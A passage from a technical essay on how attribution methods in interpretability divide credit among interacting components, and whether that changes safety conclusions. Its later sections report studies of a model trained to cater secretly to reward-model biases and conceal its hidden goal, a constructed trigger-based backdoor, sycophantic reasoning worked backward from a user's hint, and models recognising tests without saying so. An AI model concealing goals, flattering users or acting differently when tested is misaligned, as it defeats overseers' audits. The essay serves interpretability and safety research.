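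In GPT-2, the experiment changed only the normalisation layers and the activation functions. Both changes freeze one factor of a product, so the experiment shows that a convention can matter a great deal, but the only convention it tests is signal-take-all. It supports freezing only as a way to predict patching results, which are not shares of the output.

### Two methods that name different components

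*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compared RelP with EAP-IG, which combines attribution patching with the IG-inputs version of integrated gradients. It tested five Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. The six tasks were addition, Boolean logic, the names task, multiple-choice questions about colours, and an easy and a hard set of science questions.

For each of 1,000 examples per task, they selected the highest-scoring components (the top 10% in their main results). A task's circuit consists of the components selected in at least half of its examples. They ran this procedure first on attention heads and whole MLP layers, then on individual neurons.

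The two methods' scores for heads and layers had an average rank correlation of only 0.36. Li and Subramani compared circuits by dividing the number of components shared by both circuits by the number that appear in at least one.

| Circuits compared | Overlap |
|---|---|
| Same task, RelP and EAP-IG, heads and layers | 0.23 |
| Same task, RelP and EAP-IG, neurons | 0.16 |
| Two different tasks, both EAP-IG, heads and layers | 0.56 |

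Changing the method thus altered the circuit more than changing the task did. One reason is that EAP-IG tends to select the same MLP layers for every task, especially in the Gemma models. For the names task in Gemma 2 2B, MLP layers make up 95% of the EAP-IG circuit, while attention heads make up 81% of the RelP circuit. A researcher using one method would draw quite different conclusions about which part of the model performs the task than a researcher using the other. The scores agreed better in the Llama models, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.61, but the circuits of heads and layers still overlapped by only 0.15 to 0.45.

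This disagreement can't be attributed to the half rule, because the methods differ in several other ways. In these experiments, RelP freezes the attention pattern, the normalisation scale and part of each activation function, while EAP-IG freezes none of them. RelP takes one gradient, on the contrasting prompt. EAP-IG averages five along the path from that prompt to the actual one, with the first at the contrasting prompt and the last four fifths of the way along.

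Where the gradient is taken could be enough to change a ranking. In the running example, with both factors moving in a straight line, five gradients at those points give the gate 1.82 and the signal 1.92. A single gradient at the baseline gives them 0.7 and 0.8, which the half rule reduces to 0.35 and 0.40. A component that adds 1 directly to the output would rank below both factors under EAP-IG and above both under RelP, with or without the half rule.

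Checking a circuit with a second discovery method tests many choices at once. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software library, offers several discovery methods partly so that users can cross-check their circuits. It lists one method's way of splitting the cross-term in gated MLPs as an approximation. If that method disagreed with another, the split would be only one of several possible causes.

### Changing only the rule for products

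Edin and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of the rule for products. Their method, GIM, freezes the normalisation scale, modifies the gradient of softmax so that it doesn't vanish when two positions carry similar content, and halves the gradient at the products in gated MLPs, of query and key, and of attention pattern and content. They then removed each change in turn.

They tested the resulting scores for input tokens with five models on six datasets. Comprehensiveness measures how much worse the prediction gets when the top-ranked tokens are removed (higher is better), and sufficiency measures how much worse it gets when only those tokens remain (lower is better). The table shows averages over all 30 combinations of model and dataset.

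| Version | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| Without halving at products | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Without the frozen normalisation scale | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Without the softmax change | 0.66 | 0.32 |

Removing the halving made both measures worse in all 30 combinations, and on average it worsened them more than removing either of the other changes did. The rule for products can therefore change which tokens rank highest, even when nothing else changes.

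However, the alternative in this experiment was ordinary gradient times input, which counts interaction terms twice. The result is good evidence against double counting, but the experiment didn't compare two rules that both conserve credit, such as the half rule and signal-take-all. The Mamba experiment described earlier made that comparison for one kind of gate, and the half rule did better. Both experiments ranked input tokens, so neither measured how often the choice of rule changes which attention head or neuron ranks first.

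Edin and colleagues themselves call the halving an oversimplification. It assumes that a component contributes equally to both factors, but a head's output may contribute much more to one than to the other.

### Why different circuits can score equally well

When two methods name different components, a benchmark should show which is right. *MIB* (2025), the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, tests circuits by keeping the highest-scoring links, replacing the rest with their values on a contrasting prompt, and measuring how much of the model's behaviour remains. It repeats this for circuits of many sizes. One of its two scores, CMD, is the average distance from the full model's behaviour, so lower is better.

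The Llama 3.1 averages mentioned earlier, from Arora and colleagues, are CMD scores. The table breaks them down by task and adds a version of RelP that freezes attention.

| Task | Attribution patching | EAP-IG | RelP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Arithmetic | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Multiple choice | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| Science, easy | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| Science, hard | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
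| Average | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.08 |

RelP tied with plain attribution patching on average, although Arora and colleagues reported only the best of the RelP variants they tried. RelP had an advantage with individual neurons. On subject–verb agreement in the same model, about 200 neurons were enough for almost perfect results, and RelP beat integrated gradients in nearly every setting.

The other MIB score, CPR, is the average fraction of the behaviour that the circuit preserves. Edin and colleagues report very different CPR averages for the three methods, with 2.13 for GIM, 1.56 for EAP-IG and 0.93 for attribution patching, although GIM was only comparable to EAP-IG on CMD. A CPR above 1 means that the circuits produce more of the behaviour than the whole model does, which is possible because a circuit can leave out components that work against the answer. Whether a change of method appears to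 matter therefore depends partly on whether the benchmark gives higher scores to circuits that exceed the whole model.

A benchmark of this kind is also a poor way to choose between conventions. Suppose an output of 10 is the sum of 6 from one head and 4 from the product of a gate and a signal, with a baseline of zero. The best two-component circuit is the head and the signal under signal-take-all, but the head and the gate under a rule that favours the gate. Both circuits produce 6, because one factor alone produces nothing, and with three components both produce 10. The two conventions therefore get the same score at every circuit size, even though they disagree completely about the gate.

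Even this comparison isn't possible in MIB, because it treats each MLP layer as one component. The gate and the signal inside the layer are kept or removed together, so the convention matters only by changing how much credit earlier components receive.

Redundancy also causes ties. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example, an OR circuit in which two components, A and B, each copy an input of 0 or 1. A circuit containing only A reproduces the model perfectly, and so does one containing only B. Preferring smaller circuits doesn't break the tie, because these two are the same size, but further interventions rule out both. If an experimenter sets B to 1 when the input is 0, the full model outputs 1, but the circuit containing only A still outputs 0. Only the circuit with both components passes all such tests.

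The problem also occurs outside constructed examples. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found several circuits that reproduced a model's behaviour with zero error. In Yavuz's experiment, two non-overlapping subsets of the 12 neurons could each make the model prefer the intermediate answer. Among the questions where all 12 neurons together had that effect, this happened for 3 of 10 in Qwen, 7 of 10 in Llama and 7 of 8 in Gemma. It was more common when the model was less confident, although Yavuz chose the confidence cut-off after seeing some of the data.

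Li and Subramani's results for neurons are consistent with this. They measured how much more accuracy the model lost when they removed a circuit than when they removed a random set of the same size, as a fraction of the model's original accuracy. This averaged 0.49 for EAP-IG's neuron circuits and 0.50 for RelP's, although the circuits had few neurons in common. The circuits of heads and layers differed in importance, averaging 0.56 for EAP-IG and 0.11 for RelP.

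### How much ordinary settings matter

Circuits vary a great deal even when no gate is involved. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, tested 15,840 combinations of settings from published implementations on GPT-2 small and the names task. The settings included the evaluation metric, the replacement values for removed links and the sample of prompts. Of these combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of their links. About 48% of the circuits placed the behaviour mainly in early layers and 44% in late layers.

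Mahale converted each circuit into a short statement about where the behaviour is located and how many components it involves. Two random combinations led to different statements 73% of the time. Standardising the evaluation metric reduced this to 59%, but standardising the objective used to discover the circuit reduced it only to 70%. When Mahale considered only location and compared circuits of equal size, the statements differed 27% of the time, against 38% for random circuits.

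That is still a lot of disagreement for one model and one task, and none of it came from the half rule. Two methods that also treat gates differently would probably disagree at least as much, so a low overlap between them is weak evidence that the treatment of gates is the cause.

Researchers disagree about whether such circuits are different samples of one mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) varied the inputs while keeping the task fixed, and found circuits that differed in structure but were interchangeable in Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. Mahale tested this explanation and found almost no agreement in function beyond chance. The two studies varied different things in different models, so both findings could be true.

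General conclusions seem to change less between methods than lists of components do. Li and Subramani found with both methods that circuits of heads and layers are similar across examples but not specific to a task, while circuits of neurons differ across examples but are specific to a task. In GPT-2, *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* found that the circuits for the names task and for completing sequences each worked only on their own task. Two gradient methods and direct removal of each link all gave this result.

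Researchers who need a specific list of components can use attributions to find candidates and then test them. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) ranked neurons with RelP, checked the ranking against integrated gradients, and then intervened on the top-ranked neurons. They found that 18 neurons and one attention head in Pythia-1B carry most of the information that makes a verb agree with its subject.

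## Would another convention change a conclusion about safety?

Safety researchers who use attributions usually want to know which component to monitor, which one to edit, or what caused a harmful behaviour. A different convention is most likely to change conclusions about causes, because researchers can directly test their choices of what to monitor or edit.

### What each conclusion requires

A monitor raises an alarm when a component becomes active, so it works well if that activity predicts the harmful behaviour and rarely occurs without it. Measuring this takes a large sample of harmful and harmless prompts. It doesn't require dividing credit or intervening on the model, though attributions can suggest which components to try. A component can receive most of the credit for a harmful answer and still be a poor choice to monitor, because it may be just as active on harmless prompts.

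Choosing what to edit requires an intervention. Researchers can make the edit, see whether the harmful behaviour stops, and check what else changes. If the behaviour depends on a product, setting either factor to zero stops it, no matter how they divide the credit.

A claim about causes depends on a comparison between two cases. If only one component differs between them, intervening on that component is enough to test the claim. If several differ and the claim is that one contributed more than another, someone has to divide the interaction term among them.

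### A constructed case: a trigger and its content

Suppose a model contains a component d that detects a trigger phrase and a component h that holds harmful content. The score for the harmful output is d·h, where d is 1 on prompts with the trigger and 0 on all others. Harmful training raised h from 0 to 8 on every prompt.

| Comparison | Detector d | Content h | Credit to d | Credit to h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
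| With and without the trigger, after training | 0 to 1 | stays at 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Before and after training, with the trigger | stays at 1 | 0 to 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Before training without the trigger, and after training with it | 0 to 1 | 0 to 8 | 8λ | 8(1 − λ) |

The output rises from 0 to 8 in every row. When only one factor changes, the interaction term is zero, so λ has no effect. An analyst who compares prompts will attribute the whole rise to the detector, while one who compares the model before and after training will attribute it to the content. They disagree completely even if they use the same splitting rule, because they are making different comparisons, and each is right about their own.

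These values assume that the method conserves credit for the change and gives none to a component that stays the same. Freezing d fails to conserve credit when we compare the prompts, because h hasn't changed and so no component gets credit for the 8. Multiplying a halved gradient by the change in d, as RelP does, gives the detector only 4 of the 8.

Real training would probably change both factors. If it raised d from 0.5 to 1 and h from 2 to 8 on a triggered prompt, the output would rise from 1 to 8. The detector's own term would be 1, and the content's own term and the interaction term would each be 3. The content would therefore rank first under any rule that gives the detector less than five sixths of the interaction term.

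An auditor who doesn't know the trigger can't make the comparison between prompts. Arora and colleagues note that for many interesting behaviours, researchers may have no hypothesis for constructing pairs of prompts. For such cases they test a baseline of zero for every component. With that baseline the whole output of 8 is interaction, so the splitting rule has its greatest effect when the auditor doesn't know what to look for.

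In this example, the detector, d, would make a good monitor, but the content, h, would be useless because it is equally active on harmless prompts. Removing either factor stops the output on the tested prompts. But if a second trigger, e, releases the same content, the score becomes (d + e)·h. Removing h would then disable both triggers, while removing d would leave the second one working. An experiment that used only the first trigger would not reveal this difference.

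### Refusing a harmful request

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used attribution graphs with frozen attention to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku refuses harmful requests.

One prompt asked the model for an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia, which produce a toxic gas when mixed. The model's refusals usually begin with "I", so the researchers traced the credit for that word. They tested the resulting graph by removing its main groups of features and recording the model's new answers. They also traced 200 other harmful prompts and found several dozen features that consistently influenced the model's refusals. Features for particular dangers feed more general features for harmful requests, which promote a refusal.

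The features for particular dangers were active mostly on text like that used in pretraining, and the general ones mostly in conversations with a user. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learns about separate kinds of harm in pretraining and that fine-tuning then connects them to refusal.

If so, this case closely parallels the constructed one. A connection's contribution is a weight multiplied by an activation. A harmful prompt and a harmless one produce different activations, so comparing them gives the credit to the feature for the particular danger. This explains why the safeguard acted on this request. Fine-tuning changes mainly the weights, so comparing the model before and after it should give much of the credit to the new connections. That comparison explains why the safeguard exists.

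Another of their experiments gives the most direct evidence that freezing attention can change a conclusion about safety. The model began to comply with a disguised harmful request, then refused at the start of its next sentence. In the graph, features for harmful requests combined with features that mark a new sentence to promote the word "However". Another group of refusal features suppressed "However" and promoted a direct refusal beginning with "I". The researchers then set the new-sentence features to zero in two ways:

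- With the attention patterns frozen, the model mostly stopped saying "However" and refused directly.
- With the attention patterns free to respond, the model continued to comply.

The frozen version suggests that the new-sentence features affect only how the model phrases its refusal. The free version suggests that they help determine whether it refuses, and it is the better guide to the model's behaviour because attention patterns respond to such changes in normal use. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the key mechanism is missing from the graph and seems to work through attention patterns. A method that passes credit to queries and keys could credit the new-sentence features with the refusal itself, but the experiment doesn't show how much credit they would get or whether they would outrank the features for harmful requests.

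Attention also seems to explain why the model did not refuse sooner. Features for the dangerous topic were active early in the answer, but features for a request to make something dangerous became active only later. When the researchers activated one of these request features early, at ten times its later strength, the model could refuse immediately, but only if attention was allowed to change in response. Activating more general features for the topic raised the probability of a refusal to no more than 6%. A monitor based on the topic would therefore raise an alarm earlier, but probably also for many harmless questions.

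### Withholding a correct answer

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) reports preliminary work on a safeguard that acts through the attention pattern. Researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 two-choice questions, and it answered all of them correctly. When they added a statement suggesting that the user would do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A model that reliably chose the wrong answer would score near zero.

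The model still seemed to represent which answer was correct. In 93% of cases, the "correct answer" feature was more active on the correct option than on the other one. But the heads that normally fetch the letter of the correct option no longer attended to it reliably.

The researchers explained this with QK attribution. A query-side feature they call "refuse and redirect" interacted with key-side features that detect harm, and this lowered the attention score. In a standard head of this kind, the interaction was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random feature pairs. The refusal feature's interaction with the "correct answer" feature was negligible, although the researchers had considered it natural to expect the refusal feature to act against that feature directly.

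They then tested both sides:

| Intervention | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 48.1% |
| Weaken "refuse and redirect" | 93% |
| Strengthen harm detection on the wrong answer | 81% |
| Weaken harm detection on the correct answer | no consistent recovery |

Weakening "refuse and redirect" only on the query side of some middle-layer heads worked just as well as weakening it everywhere.

Different conventions would probably credit different components here. Frozen attention would attribute a wrong answer to the letter of the wrong option and give neither feature any credit for steering the heads towards it. A rule that passes credit only through the keys would credit the harm detectors but not "refuse and redirect", the feature whose removal was most effective.

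An even split between query and key would credit both sides. Suppose one query feature is multiplied by the sum of four equal key features. The query feature gets half the credit and each key feature gets an eighth. Removing the query feature eliminates the whole product, while removing one key feature eliminates only a quarter of it, so the features rank the same by credit as by the effect of removing them. The uneven results would be expected if harm detection is spread over several features. The researchers offer the same explanation, but they also found that unexplained parts of the activations interact with "refuse and redirect".

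The choice of baseline also matters. The base model, before its training as an assistant, answers all the questions correctly even with the harmful statement. If it already had the harm-detection features, comparing it with the assistant would give those features little credit, although they clearly matter in a comparison of prompts. The researchers don't know whether later training created the refusal mechanism or extended an existing one.

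Someone editing the feature would also need to know what else it does. The researchers found a similar interaction when users list medical symptoms, which the model usually answers by sending them to a doctor. Weakening the feature might therefore make the model more willing to offer diagnoses. No way of dividing credit on the multiple-choice questions would reveal this side effect.

### A hidden goal

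Lindsey and colleagues also examined a model that Sam Marks and others had deliberately given a hidden goal. Its training data included fictional documents about biases in reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. The described biases included a preference for chocolate in recipes and for poems with an extra verse about the poem itself. The model learned to cater to these biases, even some that its training had never directly rewarded, and not to reveal its reasons.

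One feature represented the idea of reward-model biases. It was active on all 100 short prompts when they were formatted as a conversation, but on only one without that format. The researchers traced several behaviours to this feature and a few related ones, again with attention frozen, and then suppressed these features.

| Behaviour | Before | After suppression |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a verse about the poem | 48% | 12% |
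| Telling a user who asked about law schools to call 911 | 42% | 6% |
| Telling the same user to vote | 56% | 0% |
| Best ingredient for a soup | "Chocolate" | "Vegetables" |

These interventions support the claim that the bias features help cause the behaviour, whatever rule divides the credit. But a different baseline could have hidden those features. The graphs multiply each feature's full activation by a weight, which in effect sets the baseline to zero. If the baseline had been another conversation, the bias features would have been active in both conversations and received almost no credit. The poetry features would have received it instead, and an auditor might have concluded that the model just had an odd habit when writing poems.

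No splitting rule could credit a component that doesn't change from the baseline, because that component has no part in any interaction term. Comparing the model with a version from before the training that instilled the hidden goal would probably have revealed the bias features. An auditor who suspects a hidden goal should therefore be wary of baselines that share the assistant format.

The chocolate example shows that credit and control can differ even without a product. The path through the bias features to "Chocolate" was weak, yet suppressing those features changed the answer. Most of the credit went to other paths, such as direct connections from features for herbs. The researchers think that training had also created a separate tendency to mention chocolate whenever recipes come up.

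These findings are compatible. If "Chocolate" scores 7, including 1 from the bias features, and "Vegetables" scores 6.5, removing that 1 point puts "Chocolate" behind and changes the answer. If an engineer edited only the bias features, the model might still choose chocolate in recipes where the margin is larger.

### Working backward from a hint

Frozen attention can also leave out the cause that matters most for safety. In another example from Lindsey and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Haiku had to multiply 5 by the cosine of a large number, which it can't calculate directly. The user claimed to have calculated by hand that the answer was 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, and the graph showed that it had found this number by dividing the user's answer by 5.

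Suppressing the features on this path moved the model away from 0.8. When the researchers changed the user's suggested answer, the written reasoning changed to match it. On a square root the model could calculate, it reached the correct answer whatever the user suggested. These results are good evidence that the suggestion shaped the reasoning.

The graph doesn't show why the model attended to the hint. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that features related to sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, directed its attention there, but a method that freezes attention can't assign those features credit for doing so. If they are responsible, an engineer who wanted to prevent this behaviour would do better to edit them than the features that divide 4 by 5. A method that traced queries and keys might identify them, but no experiment has tested this explanation.

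### Demonstrated, plausible and constructed reversals

None of these studies recomputed its attributions with a different rule for products and withdrew a safety conclusion as a result, so they don't show that changing this rule alone can reverse a published safety conclusion.

The experiment with the new-sentence features comes closest to showing that another convention would change a safety conclusion. Freezing attention changed the predicted effect of an intervention from continued compliance to refusal. But Lindsey and colleagues reported both results and relied on the one obtained without freezing attention, so no published conclusion was overturned. The experiment also compared two ways of running the model rather than two ways of dividing the same credit.

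A reversal is plausible for the withheld answers, because the interventions show that a rule crediting only keys would miss the most effective feature. It is more speculative for the cosine example, because the feature that might gain credit is a guess. The conclusion about the hidden goal could also plausibly reverse, but the baseline would cause it.

In OpenAI's search for features behind broad misalignment, described at the start, a rule that never counts interaction terms twice might also have led the researchers to choose different features for the causal test, but it would not have changed the effects of steering the features they did test.

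In a mixture-of-experts model, the choice of rule can in principle change which component ranks first. A router in these models sends each token to a few expert networks and multiplies each expert's output by a weight. Suppose one expert's weighted output adds 6 to the score for a refusal, and an attention head adds 4 directly. Under signal-take-all, the expert gets all 6 and ranks first. Under the half rule, the expert and the router's weight get 3 each, so the head ranks first. Removing the expert might not lower the score by 6, because the router could send the token to another expert.

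The reversal disappears if the analyst treats the expert and its weight as one component. Similarly, a claim that a whole attention head is responsible for refusals doesn't depend on how credit is divided between its pattern and its content. The division matters once the claim extends to the earlier components that supply the pattern and content.

### Does steering settle what matters?

For editing a model, the rule for dividing credit usually matters little, because engineers can test a feature's effect directly by steering or ablation. If suppressing a feature reliably prevents a harmful behaviour and does little damage elsewhere, an engineer doesn't need to know whether the feature deserved 40% or 60% of the credit.

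However, researchers can test only the components they have found. Ameisen and colleagues typically remove about nine tenths of the nodes from an attribution graph before interpreting it, which loses 20% of the behaviour explained. A feature that acts only through attention patterns gets no credit in the graph, so this step would remove it and researchers would not think to test it by steering.

Some apparent confirmations of the graph are also automatic. When Lindsey and colleagues steer a feature, they fix the activations before a chosen layer at their altered values, which guarantees that any effects on features before that layer agree with the graph. They therefore consider changes in the model's output the most important evidence.

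The strength of an intervention also matters. Lindsey and colleagues often suppress a feature by setting it to a negative multiple of its original value. This can show that the feature can change the answer, but it may exaggerate how much the answer depended on the feature. In the constructed case, setting d to −1 changes the score from 8 to −8, twice the effect of removing the detector.

Removing a circuit can also have a large effect that isn't specific to the circuit's task. Li and Subramani measured how much accuracy on a task fell when they removed that task's circuit, and how much it fell when they removed another task's circuit. With circuits of heads and layers found by EAP-IG, removing the task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's. With RelP, the difference was 5.4 points. These were not safety tasks, but the same control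 would be valuable for a supposed refusal circuit, because a model that stops refusing after losing a tenth of its components may simply be damaged.

An intervention can fail even when the explanation it tests is correct. If the researchers studying withheld answers had tried only weakening harm detection on the correct option, they might have rejected an explanation that their other experiments support. Backup heads can also make a real cause look unimportant.

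Steering doesn't answer every question about responsibility. When d is 1 and h is 8, removing either one lowers the harmful output by 8. Someone deciding whether to blame the training data that taught the content or the data that taught the trigger would learn only that the behaviour requires both.

### How far safety decisions rest on attributions

In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues advised against relying heavily on their graphs for safety audits. They estimated that the graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They wrote that an audit that found nothing wrong should provide only "a very modest update" against the possibility that a model is dangerous, because the method could easily have missed the problem.

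At least one assessment of a new model has since used attributions. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic published with the model in February 2026, describes experiments with attribution graphs in its alignment assessment. It lists them alongside other interpretability tools, and the word "experimented" suggests they played a supporting role.

Another tool from the assessment of Opus 4.6 avoids dividing credit. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. The descriptions helped them find cases where Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested but did not say so, and they corroborated these findings with independent methods. Such a description indicates what an activation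 represents, which can be enough for a monitor, but it doesn't measure how much the activation contributed to the model's behaviour.

That gap matters when researchers use such readouts to support a causal claim. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic reports a score for evaluation awareness, the recognition that a situation is a test. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript, and a judge gives the transcript a high score if the internal readouts connect this awareness to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored high on 43% of transcripts and Opus 5.5 on 36%.

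In a LessWrong post, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the system card gives little or no estimate of how evaluation awareness changes the model's behaviour. The objection is reasonable, because a judge's view that awareness shaped a choice is neither an attribution nor an intervention. Suppressing the awareness and rerunning the same tests would measure its effect without dividing credit.

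Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into components and describing how these interact, but it now concentrates more on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, *Interpretability team priorities update*, 3 December 2026).

One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes their outputs less useful for monitoring. Another is the growing need to investigate actual incidents of unwanted behaviour. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has also proved difficult, while translating internal activity into text has been easier. Anthropic now runs monitors based on such tools in production, although Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

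Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, moving from ambitious reverse engineering towards problems on which it can measure progress. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about this change, cites Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an influence. The talk treats steering a model to suppress this awareness of being tested as useful, even without a full explanation of the model.

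These changes make it less likely that a safety decision will depend on how a method divides credit between a gate and a signal. But the rules for products can still affect the newer tools. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes the J++ lens, which uses averaged gradients to read out the concepts a model represents in its intermediate layers. The lens calculates these gradients with layer-wise relevance propagation, so a different rule for products could change which concepts appear in the readout.

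The J++ lens identified intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than two earlier versions. One of those, the R-lens, already used relevance propagation, so the improvement over it must come from other changes, such as grouping similar activations and discarding noisy groups.
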